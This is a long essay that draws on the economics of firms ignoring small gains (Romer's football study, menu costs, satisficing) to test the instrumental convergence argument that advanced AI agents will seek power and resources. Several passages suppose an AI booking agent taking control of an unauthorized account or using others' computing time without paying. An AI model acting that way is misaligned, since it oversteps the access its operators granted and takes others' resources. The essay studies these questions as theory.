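# Do Firms Act on Small Advantages, and What Does That Suggest About AI Agents?

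## Small margins, firms and the instrumental convergence thesis

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) found nine occasions, early in National Football League (NFL) games, when a team had one play left and two yards to cover for a touchdown. All nine times, the team kicked for three points instead. He estimated that trying for the touchdown, which is worth about seven points, would have raised the team's chance of winning by about three percentage points.

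An NFL team is a firm, and its coach is a manager whose pay averaged roughly $3 million a year when Romer wrote. Other firms pass up gains too, and economists have measured how often and argued about why. Their findings bear on AI because several arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that an agent (an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) will take any step that helps it, however slightly. Nobody can test that assumption on the superhuman agents those arguments concern. Firms can be studied now, and they offer a rough, though disputable, comparison because they are large and capable, their goal is fairly clear, and economists can measure the profit they fail to earn.

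### Two claims in one thesis

The assumption about agents comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals would benefit from the same means, and so would tend to pursue them. Bostrom lists five such means, which are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would not want power for its own sake, but more computers would let it calculate more decimals, and it could not calculate any if it were switched off.

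Bostrom calls certain things convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that there are things that would help agents reach a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad notes that many later writers state only the first claim and either assume the second or argue that it follows.

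Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also distinguishes between what would help him and what he will pursue. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

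Goal Realization supplies what philosophers call a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of an act but which other reasons can outweigh. If resources would help an agent, it has a pro tanto reason to get them, but whether it tries depends on its reasons not to.

Bostrom also writes that an agent must weigh the benefits of a technology against the resources and effort needed to obtain it, learn it and integrate it with what the agent already uses. An agent might even prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence takes too many resources to maintain. His example is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. But he thinks that a sufficiently advanced agent could make some acquisitions with so few resources that the expense would hardly matter. Once a machine can build self-copying space probes, it can collect the resources of distant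 stars with a single launch, and the expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were "somewhat marginal" in value.

In a footnote he gives an extreme example of this. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, could use extra resources to check indefinitely that it had made 32. Each check would raise its expected utility by less than the one before. A factory manager would stop after the second count, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

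Gallow objects to the premise about falling costs. A cost, he says, is something the agent does not want, so anyone who claims that costs are low for a superintelligence is already claiming to know what it wants. I̶t̶

 seems a better objection to some costs than to others. An agent that dislikes harming people pays that cost however clever it is. Time and effort are different: almost any goal gives an agent some reason to economize on them, and a more capable agent needs less of both.

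### Why small advantages are the hard case

The inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is weakest when an action helps only slightly. Suppose an action raises an agent's chance of reaching its goal by *d*, the agent values the goal at *V*, and it weighs the action's drawbacks at *c*. Goal Realization requires only that *d* be greater than zero, while Goal Pursuit requires that *d* × *V* be greater than *c*. When *d* is large, the two conditions are nearly equivalent, because few drawbacks are big enough to outweigh the benefit. When *d* is tiny, the first condition still holds, but a little effort, a little risk or a mild scruple can be enough to make the second fail.

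Suppose an agent that books travel succeeds 99 times in 100. If control of a second, unauthorized account would raise that to 99.1, the account is instrumentally useful, and Goal Realization is true of it. The gain is a thousandth of the value of a booked trip. Gallow describes a case with no gain at all, in which an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

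Many imaginable goals are modest, and an agent can already reach them fairly reliably, so great power would improve its chances only slightly. The claim that agents with nearly *any* goal will seek power therefore depends heavily on whether agents act on small advantages. An agent that took each of a thousand slight advantages might also end up with a great deal of influence without ever making a dramatic bid for it.

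Arguments for catastrophe need a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of agents would pursue convergent goals to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish this claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it helps much with prediction, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which option gives it more power. He expects the idea to predict better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, a case far removed from small margins.

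Thorstad also mentions, but leaves to others, the difficulty that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize for them. Firms are most useful as evidence on this point, because economists long assumed the same of firms and then looked for exceptions.

### Terms, and a rule for when anyone acts

The economics of untaken gains has its own vocabulary. One invented bakery business, which earns $200,000 a year, will do for all the examples.

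| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | An available improvement; a small margin is small relative to what the decision maker already achieves | A cheaper flour supplier would add $400 a year |
| Profit maximization | Choosing, among all available actions, the one with the highest expected profit | The owner compares every possible price for a loaf and charges the best one |
| Satisficing | Searching until an option meets a target, then stopping, even if better options remain | The owner wants flour under $1 a kilo and signs with the first mill that offers it |
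| Organizational slack | Resources a firm holds or pays out beyond what it needs to keep operating | A second delivery van sits idle most days |
| X-inefficiency | The gap between a firm's actual cost and the lowest cost at which it could produce the same output | A batch costs $900 when the same ovens and staff could make it for $800 |
| Agency problem | A conflict that arises when the person who decides does not bear the full gain or loss | A shop manager would do the haggling over flour, and the owner would keep the savings |

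These ideas overlap. Dixon (2019), in *Almost-Maximization as a Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, describes firms with enough slack to leave their managers some discretion, and considers decision makers who change course only when the gain passes a certain threshold. A simple rule makes the threshold explicit: **a decision maker acts when the gain they notice, multiplied by the share of it they keep, exceeds their cost of acting.**

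Suppose the bakery's shop manager gets a bonus of 5 per cent of profit, and changing the flour supplier would take an afternoon of phone calls, time she values at $60. She would keep only $20 of the $400 gain, so she doesn't switch. The owner would keep all of it and would make the calls. The rule makes two additions to the earlier inequality, which assumed that the agent sees the gain and keeps all of it.

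An outsider who looks at the bakery sees only that it still buys the dearer flour. That single fact can mean four things.

1. The gain was not worth its cost. Changing mills might mean $600 of test batches and new paperwork, in which case staying put *is* the profit-maximizing choice.
2. Nobody noticed it. The cheaper mill never sent a quotation, so the gain that entered anyone's reckoning was zero.
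3. The person who decided did not benefit, as with the manager and her $20.
4. The firm had other aims. The owner's brother runs the dearer mill, and she would rather buy from him.

The first two readings can be hard to separate, since a manager may fail to notice a gain because looking for it takes time. A more capable decision maker, one that thinks faster and notices more, would pass up fewer gains for these two reasons. This would not change the fourth case, where the owner has seen the $400 and does not want it on those terms. Thorstad's example of the unrobbed bank belongs with the fourth reading, and Gallow's example of the unmade billion mostly with the first.

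The football case shows how hard it can be to choose between readings. Acting on the advantage took almost no extra effort, since the coach had to call some play anyway. It is also less plausible than usual that teams failed to notice the advantage, because the same decision came up repeatedly and every team could see what the others did. The journalist Michael Lewis favoured the third reading in a passage reprinted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*: going for it "may be excellent football strategy, but it's a risky career move." Romer left open whether teams were failing to maximize or pursuing a more complicated objective. In the passage excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006), he treats it as a natural possibility that the people involved cared about more than winning and losing. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) examined the seasons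 from 2002 to 2013, broadly confirmed the gap Romer had found, and pointed to attitudes to risk as part of the explanation. That could fit the third reading if the coach was protecting his job, or the fourth if the club shared his caution.

### Friedman's "as if" defence

Economists have long had a reply to the objection that real managers do not calculate the way the theory describes, and Milton Friedman gave the best-known version in 1953. He argued that firms behave *as if* they were seeking to maximize their expected returns and knew everything about their costs and their customers' demand, whether or not their managers do the calculations. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles and collisions, and the leaves on a tree grow as if each were looking for the most sunlight. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions,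 and he thought that asking businessmen how they reach decisions was about as good a test as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

What keeps firms near the maximum, on this view, is survival. A firm whose habits happen to bring it close to the best available profit prospers and grows, and one whose habits do not loses resources, whatever its managers think they are doing. (Armen Alchian had made a similar argument from selection in 1950.)

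The defence makes the easiest evidence against profit maximization inconclusive. If a hundred managers say that they price by rule of thumb, Friedman can answer that the rule may land near the optimum. But the defence is limited, because Friedman asked only that a theory approximate well enough for the purpose in hand. His example was the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather in the same air. An economist predicting whether a tax on flour will raise the price of bread can ignore the bakery's missing $400, just as the formula ignores air resistance on the ball. The $400 does matter to someone who wants to know whether capable organizations take every small gain.

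So neither interviews nor successful predictions about prices can settle whether firms maximize profits. Someone has to work out what the firm could have earned from the best available action, given its information and means, and subtract what it did earn. The difference is the profit the firm missed, and it is laborious to measure. Romer says that large firms' decisions are usually complicated and the data hard to get, so the case for firm maximization "rests much more on logical argument than empirical evidence."

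He chose football because winning could stand in for profit and play-by-play records existed for 732 regular-season games from 1998 to 2000. Using the first quarters of those games, he estimated the value of each position on the field as the average number of points by which the team with the ball would go on to outscore its opponent. A successful kick from the two-yard line was worth about 2.4 points, because the team scores three but must then kick the ball to its opponent, which is worth 0.6 points to the opponent. Trying for the touchdown was worth about 3.7 points, partly because a team that fails leaves its opponent near its own goal line. Each point early in the game added about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so the difference of 1.3 points accounts for the three percentage points that the nine teams gave up.

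One weakness is that teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances from third-down plays. He checked these estimates against 1,338 real fourth-down attempts from the wider sample of games and found almost no difference, though teams may have gone for it when their chances were unusually good. The case for going for it near the goal line has plenty of room for error anyway, because a touchdown attempt there needed to succeed only 18 per cent of the time to be the better choice, and the actual rate was about 45 per cent.

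The stakes were much smaller over a whole game. In those 732 first quarters, teams kicked when they should have gone for it 959 times, or about twice every three games per team, and each mistake lost them about a third of a point on average. Getting all of those first-quarter decisions right would have raised a team's chance of winning a game by roughly half a percentage point. Over the sixteen-game seasons of the time, that is about one extra win every twelve years, which a coach would have had trouble noticing in his own results.

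## How much profit is lost by stopping short of the optimum

The bakery that stayed with its more expensive mill gave up $400 a year. If it also charges a few cents too little for a loaf, it loses some more profit, but usually much less than the size of the mistake would suggest, because profit barely changes near the most profitable price.

### Why profit is flat near its peak

Suppose a firm sells *a* − *bp* units at price *p*, and each unit costs *c* to make. Its profit is (*p* − *c*)(*a* − *bp*). Call the best price *p\** and suppose the firm raises its price above that by a small amount *e*. It earns *e* more on each of the *a* − *bp\** units it was selling, but it loses *be* sales, each of which was bringing in *p\** − *c*. At the best price this gain and this loss are equal. If they weren't, the firm could earn more by moving its price one way or the other, and *p\** would not be the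 best price. One correction remains, because the firm cannot collect the extra *e* on the *be* units it no longer sells. That comes to *be*², and a price cut gives the same result, so:

**profit at *p\** − profit at *p* = *b*(*p* − *p\**)²**

Doubling the error quadruples the loss, and halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

A firm that sells 100 − *p* units at price *p*, with a unit cost of 20, makes the most profit at a price of 60. It then sells 40 units and makes 40 on each, for a profit of 1,600.

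| Price | Error in price | Profit | Loss | Loss as share of best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | none | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 57 | 5% too low | 1,591 | 9 | 0.56% |
| 54 | 10% too low | 1,564 | 36 | 2.25% |
| 48 | 20% too low | 1,456 | 144 | 9% |
| 40 | 33% too low | 1,200 | 400 | 25% |

Errors in output reduce profit in the same way. If the firm makes 43 units instead of 40 and sells them at the highest price that sells them all, its profit is again 9 below the maximum.

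Real demand curves are rarely straight lines, but the result holds approximately for any smooth profit curve whose peak lies inside the firm's range of choices. It fails where the curve has a corner. For example, if a rival sells an identical product for 60, a firm that charges 60.50 may lose all its customers.

The share of profit lost to a pricing error also depends on the firm's markup. With straight-line demand, it equals the square of the ratio of the error to the markup, so an error of 3 on a markup of 40 loses (3/40)², or 0.56 per cent. If the unit cost is instead 50 and demand is 70 − *p*, the best price is still 60 and an error of 3 still costs 9, but the best profit is only 100, so the firm loses 9 per cent.

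*Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), by the agricultural economist David Pannell, gives an example of farmers in Western Australia spreading lime on acidic soil. In one case the most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earned within 5 per cent of the maximum profit. A farmer could therefore spread a third less than the best rate, or over half more, and hardly notice the loss. Pannell thinks farmers should use this freedom to consider other things, such as risk and cash flow. He also doubts that 2.7 tonnes is the true optimum, because estimating the profit curve involves measurement error and guesswork.

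### Menu costs and near-rationality

A firm that changes its prices has to print new catalogues and tell its salespeople. Economists call these expenses menu costs. N. Gregory Mankiw's *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (1985) argues that they can explain why prices often stay put when demand falls, though many economists had thought them too small. When a firm's price is already close to the one that maximizes profit, changing it adds so little profit that even a small menu cost can outweigh the gain.

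In his model, a monopolist sets its price in advance and then finds that demand across the economy is lower than it expected. Costs have fallen along with demand, so the price is now too high. Suppose that in the example above this leaves the firm charging the equivalent of 63 when 60 would be best. If it cut the price to 60, it would sell 3 more units and earn 40 on each, or 120. But it would also collect 3 less on each of the 37 units it already sells, or 111, so its net gain would be 9. If new catalogues cost 10, the firm does better to leave its price unchanged.

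The 111 the firm loses by lowering its price goes to its customers, so it is not a loss to the economy as a whole. Customers also value the 3 extra units at 4.5 more than they pay for them. The total benefit of the price cut is therefore 124.5, almost fourteen times the firm's own gain of 9, but a cost of 10 is enough to stop the firm from making it.

Mankiw calculated the same ratio for a 1 per cent fall in demand, about the size of a typical monetary shock in the postwar United States. The benefit to society was 23 times the firm's gain with a demand elasticity of ten, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by about 10 per cent, and more than 200 times with an elasticity of two. The ratio grows without limit as the shock gets smaller, because the firm's gain shrinks with the square of the pricing error while society's gain shrinks only in proportion to it.

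The firm is close to its maximum profit even though the economy is far from its maximum total benefit. A monopolist that charges 60 for something that costs 20 to make already sells too little from society's point of view, and each further lost sale reduces total benefit by about 40. This also explains an asymmetry in Mankiw's results. When demand rises and the firm doesn't raise its price, it sells more than it planned, which may leave society better off. If society does lose, the loss is no larger than the menu cost.

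George Akerlof and Janet Yellen reached a similar conclusion in the same year without menu costs. They called behaviour near-rational when it is suboptimal but loses very little compared with the optimum. In their model, some firms leave prices and wages unchanged after a shock while the rest adjust. The firms that don't adjust lose an amount proportional to the square of the shock, but output and employment change in proportion to the shock itself. In *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations*, the same combination of small private losses and larger effects on output arises in a competitive market. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985) trace the large effects to an aggregate demand externality: when a firm cuts its price, it slightly raises demand for everyone else's goods, but it has no reason to count that benefit.

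In Mankiw's model, a firm that leaves its price unchanged is still maximizing profit, because printing new catalogues would cost more than the better price would earn. Akerlof and Yellen instead treat the firm's failure to adjust as a mistake, but one that loses it little profit.

In a one-off choice, a firm that must pay a menu cost *z* to change its price will do so only if *b*(*p* − *p\**)² is greater than *z*, so it tolerates any error smaller than the square root of *z*/*b*. In the example, a cost of 9 makes it tolerate an error of 3. Cutting the cost a hundredfold, to 0.09, reduces the tolerated error only tenfold, to 0.3. In *Relative price changes*, this "range of inaction" means that firms respond to large shocks and ignore small ones. The firm in *Bounds for Standard Errors in Combined Data* (2026) sells several products and weighs a fixed menu cost against a loss proportional to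 the sum of its squared price errors. In *Inflation and the Distortion of Relative Prices* (2026), the threshold for changing a price rises with the menu cost and falls to zero as that cost does.

Menu costs are not always negligible, and *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) also covers firms whose customers resent price rises, so that raising a price has a cost and cutting it has none. But even a small weekly loss can exceed the menu cost if it lasts long enough, because the firm pays for new catalogues once and loses money on a wrong price every week. If the wrong price costs 9 a week and the catalogues cost 100, a firm that ignores interest should keep its price through an 11-week slump and change it for a 12-week one. In an extension of Mankiw's work, Nath and Stretcher (2005) found that menu costs may need to be relatively large to stop a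 firm adjusting to a shock that it believes is permanent.

### Untaken options

The flat top of the profit curve protects a firm only when it has already found roughly the right choice and is adjusting it. A firm that fails to claim a tax refund, by contrast, loses the full amount, whether that is $1,000 or $2,000. Pannell's lime example includes both cases. The choice between 2 tonnes and 4 hardly matters, but either is "vastly better than none at all."

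The firm in the example would lose far more by ignoring a useful technology than by adopting it and leaving its price unchanged. Suppose it could buy a machine that cuts its unit cost from 20 to 19. If it installs the machine and keeps its price at 60, it earns 1 more on each of its 40 units, or 40 in total. Lowering the price to the new optimum of 59.50 adds only 0.25. If the machine instead cuts the unit cost to 18, the firm earns 80 more at the old price, and moving to the new optimum of 59 adds 1. Doubling the saving per unit roughly doubles the loss from ignoring the machine and quadruples the much smaller loss from not adjusting the price.

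| | Margin near an optimum | Untaken option |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A price 5 per cent too low | An unclaimed refund or unused machine |
| If the error or option is half as large | The loss falls to a quarter | The loss falls to a half |
| What it takes to make neglect worthwhile | A very small cost of acting | A cost of acting about as large as the option |

The profit that retail chains lose by charging the same price in very different stores belongs mostly in the middle column. Romer's football teams were closer to the right-hand column, because a coach had to choose between a kick and a touchdown attempt and couldn't move slightly closer to the best play. The gain from an option not taken can still be small, as with a $5 refund that isn't worth an afternoon of paperwork.

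### Which kind of margin extra resources resemble

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists resources such as time, space, matter and free energy among the convergent means. For an agent short of these, getting more is much more like taking an unused option than correcting a slightly wrong price.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should divide its resources among its subsystems until a little more would add the same expected utility in any of them. Suppose an agent has 100 hours of computing time for two tasks, and *x* hours spent on a task produce 10√*x* units of whatever the agent wants. Its best division is 50 hours each, for about 141.4 units. If it moves 5 hours from one task to the other, it loses only about 0.18 units, whereas 5 extra hours would gain it about 3.5 units, roughly twenty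 times as much. An agent may therefore be quite careless about dividing its resources and still have a good reason to want more.

Suppose an agent can rent as much computing time as it wants at a price equal to 0.71 units an hour. It should rent until the last hour is worth what it costs, which in this example happens at about 100 hours. Five more hours would produce 3.5 units but cost slightly more, so the agent is near its peak profit and has almost nothing to gain from renting more. Five hours taken without paying would still be worth the full 3.5 units. An agent with a generous budget may therefore have little reason to rent more computers and a considerably stronger reason to use somebody else's without paying, unless it takes into account the risk or the wrongness of doing so.

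Resources also lose value when the agent has nearly reached its goal. The booking agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 can gain at most one more booking in every hundred, whatever it acquires. Tarsney's model has a ceiling of this kind because it confines utilities to between 0 and 1. Near the ceiling, extra resources are like a price adjustment in that a very small drawback is enough to outweigh the gain. But a firm that goes past the best price loses money, whereas an agent near its ceiling, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, still gains a little from more resources.

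The formal arguments for power-seeking mostly leave out how much an agent gains by seeking power. As Thorstad explains, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, moving towards a larger set of options is optimal for at least as many arrangements of an agent's rewards as moving towards a smaller one. The proof counts arrangements but does not measure how much an agent would lose by choosing the smaller set. That omission does not matter for an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, as Tarsney's does, because even the slightest difference decides its choice. Tarsney calls the assumption that agents behave this way substantive. One defence of it is that training would remove any other kind of agent, since such agents expose themselves to sure losses, but he is sceptical of this. A near-rational agent could agree that more power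 was better for it and still not seek it when the difference was slight.

The longer that agent runs, the less reason it has to be indifferent to a small gain. Self-Aware Systems points out that an agent has to discover and install an efficiency improvement only once but benefits from it for as long as it runs, just as a firm pays only once for its new catalogues.

### How near the peak are firms?

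The formula for the loss takes *p\** as given and calculates the profit lost by missing it by a given amount. It doesn't show that firms price near *p\**. A firm that charges 40 when it should charge 60 loses a quarter of its possible profit, but someone who knows only that its price hasn't changed in years might mistake it for a firm that charges 57.

Friedman's survival argument is one reason to expect firms to set prices close to the optimum, but the argument gets weaker as they approach it. A firm that loses 0.56 per cent of its profit is at very little disadvantage against a rival that charges exactly the optimal price.

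Small experiments don't settle the question either. If the bakery tried charging five cents more for a loaf and then five cents less, and profit hardly moved, it could reasonably conclude that its price was about right, but the test wouldn't show whether it should be supplying restaurants.

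## Satisficing: searching only until a target is met

In 1939 two Oxford economists, R. L. Hall and Charles Hitch, published what they had learned from asking 38 businessmen about their prices. *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing* (Kishore, 2020) lists them as 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders.

Economic theory predicted that these men would compare marginal revenue (what one more sale adds to a firm's revenue) with marginal cost (what it adds to the firm's costs) and keep selling until the two were equal. The firm in the earlier example, which sells 100 − *p* units at price *p* and makes each for 20, reaches that point at a price of 60. Its fortieth sale adds 21 to revenue and 20 to costs, and a forty-first would add only 19 to revenue.

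Most of the businessmen instead worked out the full cost of a unit, including a share of overheads such as rent, and added a customary profit margin. Kishore reports that they thought of the result as the "right price", the one they ought to charge.

Overheads should not affect the best price, because the firm owes the same rent whatever it charges. Under full-cost pricing, however, the price depends on the margin the firm adds, and it may be far from the best one. Suppose the firm has overheads of 800 and spreads them over the 40 units it expects to sell, which brings its full cost to 40 a unit. A margin of 10 per cent gives a price of 44, which earns 1,344 before overheads instead of the possible 1,600. A margin of 50 per cent gives 60, which is the best price.

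The American economist Richard Lester raised a similar doubt about wages in 1946. A minimum wage had raised labour costs in the southern United States relative to the North, yet employment in some affected industries had grown faster in the South. When Lester asked firms how they responded to higher wages, they mostly mentioned improving efficiency, buying machinery and trying harder to sell, and seldom mentioned cutting output. Some of those answers fit profit maximization, since a machine may be worth buying only when labour is expensive. But a firm that can become more efficient when wages rise could presumably have done so before.

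Fritz Machlup replied to Hall and Hitch and to Lester in the same year, with an argument much like the one Friedman later made about the billiard player. His point was that a driver can overtake a lorry without measuring speeds or distances, and a manager can have a fair idea of whether another order would be profitable without having heard of marginal revenue.

Williams (1970) found behavior close to what Machlup described. The entrepreneurs he studied showed no explicit understanding of marginal analysis, but many had developed a cruder version of it, and they seemed to weigh what an order would cost against what it would bring in. They often reacted slowly and worked from imprecise information, so they reached only a rough optimum.

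In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Herbert Simon pointed out that nobody had directly observed a firm equating marginal cost with marginal revenue. He thought the facts economists offered instead would also be true of firms and people who did not maximize. For example, customers buy less of a thing when its price rises, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that this would happen under many other decision rules, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Simon also remarked that economists who defended maximization as accurate enough for their purposes were themselves satisficing.

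### Simon's procedure

Simon's doubts began in the mid-1930s, when he studied recreation in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The two managers seemed to agree about the programme's aims, but they argued constantly about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising children's play. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar of either achieved. One manager thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children could play with adult help.

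In 1955 Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a procedure that someone in this position could follow:

1. Set an aspiration level, which is a result that would be good enough.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that reaches the level, and stop looking.
4. Raise the level if good enough options have been easy to find, and lower it if they have been hard to find.

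Simon later named this satisficing. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes an offer of $16,000, even though somebody might have offered $25,000 the following week. Simon did not suppose that the seller would turn down $25,000 if he had both offers at once. The seller accepts $16,000 because offers come one at a time, and he has to answer each before he sees the next.

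The procedure also works for someone who has several aims and no common scale for comparing them. A person choosing a job can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept the first job that meets all three.

Satisficing saves a great deal of calculation. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon analyzed two such positions, looking for a clearly good line of play rather than the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

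Satisficing reduces the search, but it makes the choice depend on the order in which the options come up. A house seller's offers arrive in a definite order, but Simon acknowledged that he had no theory to predict the order in which a chess player considers moves. The same uncertainty applies to an AI agent that satisfices. Suppose someone tells the booking agent that 98 successes in 100 are enough. While it succeeds 99 times in 100, it has no reason to use the unauthorized account that would raise its rate to 99.1. If its rate fell to 97 in 100, it would start looking for remedies, and whether it used the account would depend partly on whether it thought of that remedy first.

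### Targets that move

Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon, turned his procedure into a theory of the firm in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They describe a firm as having targets for things like sales, costs and profit. While results meet the targets, the firm keeps to its usual routines, and slack can build up. When results fall short, it searches for a remedy, first near the symptom and near what it already does, and more widely only if that fails.

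Where a search starts also depends on who is searching. Simon describes how he and a colleague compared executives' accounts of the main problem facing a company in a business-school case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization.

Cyert and March made each new target depend on the old target, the firm's own recent results and the results of comparable firms. A simpler rule leaves out the other firms and moves the target halfway towards the latest result:

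**next target = old target + ½ × (profit − old target)**

Suppose the bakery's owner follows this rule. She looks for savings only after a year when profit misses the target, and then takes the first one she finds. A cheaper mill has a standing offer that would save her $400 a year, and accepting it would take one afternoon.

| Year | Target | Profit | Does she look for savings? | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
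| 1 | $196,000 | $200,000 | No | $198,000 |
| 2 | $198,000 | $202,000 | No | $200,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $206,000 | No | $203,000 |
| 4 | $203,000 | $202,000 | Yes, and she changes mills | $202,500 |
| 5 | $202,500 | $202,400 | Yes, and she finds $400 on packaging | $202,450 |

Her profit and the mill's offer are the same in year 4 as in year 2. She ignores the offer in year 2 because she earns more than she expected, and takes it in year 4 because a good third year has raised her expectations. If she had changed mills after the first year, she would have saved $1,200 by the end of the fourth.

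In year 5, the flour saving raises her profit to $202,400, with business otherwise the same as in year 4. She is still $100 short of her target, so she looks again and finds the packaging saving. In year 6, the two savings together bring her profit to $202,800, which is $300 above her target, and she stops looking.

If her profit had stayed at $200,000 from the start, she would never have looked. Her target would have risen from $196,000 to $198,000, then $199,000, then $199,500, without ever reaching her profit. A firm that bases its target only on its own results can therefore ignore the same small gain for as long as business is steady.

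Comparing her profit with a rival's can prompt a satisfied owner to search. Suppose a rival bakery earns $210,000, and over a year the owner moves her target halfway towards $205,000, the average of the rival's profit and her own. Her target is then $200,500. Her profit is still $200,000, which is now below her target, so she calls the mill.

Firms that compare their profits with an average can also end up better off than firms that maximize. *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* (Armstrong and Huck, 2010) describes models in which each firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least the average across several markets, and otherwise tries another at random. Suppose, for example, that there are two markets with two firms each. If both firms in a market keep prices high, they earn 3 each, and if both cut prices, they earn 1 each. If only one cuts, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

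When all four firms keep prices high, all are satisfied. Suppose one firm then cuts its price by accident. Its rival now earns 0 and is the only firm below the new average of 2.5, so it experiments and ends up cutting its price too. Both firms in that market now earn 1 against an average of 2, so both experiment until they return to high prices. A maximizer in a one-off contest would cut its price to earn 4 instead of 3. The satisficers do not look for that gain, and they end up earning 3 each instead of 1, while their customers pay higher prices.

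A firm cannot lower its target indefinitely, however, because it has to earn enough to stay in business.

### Firms above and below their targets

Cyert and March tested the idea in 1956 on a few manufacturers of farm implements. Armstrong and Huck report that a firm was more likely to pursue cost cuts or extra sales if it was close to breaking even or if its costs were above the industry average. The theory predicts this, though the sample was very small. But a firm with unusually high costs has more to save, so a profit maximizer in its position might also have searched harder.

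A laboratory experiment on mergers gives a cleaner comparison. Each player ran a firm in a market of three or four firms, choosing how much to produce for 25 rounds. Two of the firms then merged for another 25 rounds, with one of their two players in charge and both sharing the profit. Theory predicts that the merger will hurt them, because the merged firm should produce less than the two did separately and the other firms should expand. In a four-firm market, the merging firms' combined share should fall from a half to a third.

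The merged firms consistently produced more than their rivals. In the markets that began with four firms, they earned about as much as the two firms had earned in total before merging. The experimenters ran further versions to rule out other explanations and concluded that the most likely one was something like satisficing, with the players trying to keep the profit they were used to. The players had only a few minutes, played for small sums, and had no colleagues or shareholders to satisfy.

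Neither study recorded anyone's target. *Satisficing in sales competition* (Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues, 2009) asked for targets directly. In it, 128 students played sellers in two-firm markets for 24 rounds. In each round, a student stated how much to sell, how much the rival would probably sell and what profit to aim for, under weak, middling and strong demand. For the first 12 rounds, the software did not let students continue until their planned sales would meet their own profit targets if their forecasts were right.

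Most of the students satisficed, and when their plans and targets conflicted, they tended to change the target. However, for half the experiment, the software had trained them to satisfice. The definition of satisficing also included students who maximized profit and set their target at the maximum, so the result does not show that students stopped short of the best choice.

The largest study, McCann and Shinkle's *Attention to Fairness versus Profits* (2017), used survey data on more than 3,000 firms in 15 countries, including answers about whether they could charge more. UNSW BusinessThink's *When a satisfactory price beats a maximal mark-up* reports that slightly more than 16 per cent of the firms said they could raise prices without losing any sales. The share was 43 per cent when it included firms that could raise prices and sell only slightly less.

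The wider figure is weak evidence that firms price too low, because a firm already charging the most profitable price could truthfully give the same answer. In the running example, raising the price from 60 to 61 would cut sales only slightly, from 40 units to 39, but profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,599. The 16 per cent figure is stronger evidence, because a firm that really would lose no customers at a higher price is giving up profit, at least for now.

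McCann and Shinkle think these firms knowingly hold prices down out of fairness. Firms were more likely to do this if their own suppliers did the same for them, if their customers did not press them to cut costs, and if they were in countries whose culture put more weight on generosity and kindness. Firms that were doing well compared with their competitors were also more likely to hold prices down, which fits a theory that firms relax once they pass a target.

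Unlike Simon's house seller, who never sees the $25,000 offer, these managers believe they can see the extra profit, and they decline it. McCann and Shinkle say the behaviour is "not due to cognitive limitations". It mostly fits the last of the four readings of an untaken gain, in which the firm has other aims. McCann and Shinkle also caution that many firms do try to maximize.

Self-reports have limits that a large sample does not remove. A manager who says that sales would hold up at a higher price is making a forecast that the survey did not test. Managers may also prefer to describe themselves as fair rather than timid or unsure. Shinkle acknowledges that a firm that holds back today may earn more in the long run because customers and suppliers will treat it better. Such a firm may be maximizing profit over a longer period than the question covered.

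### Is satisficing only maximization with search costs?

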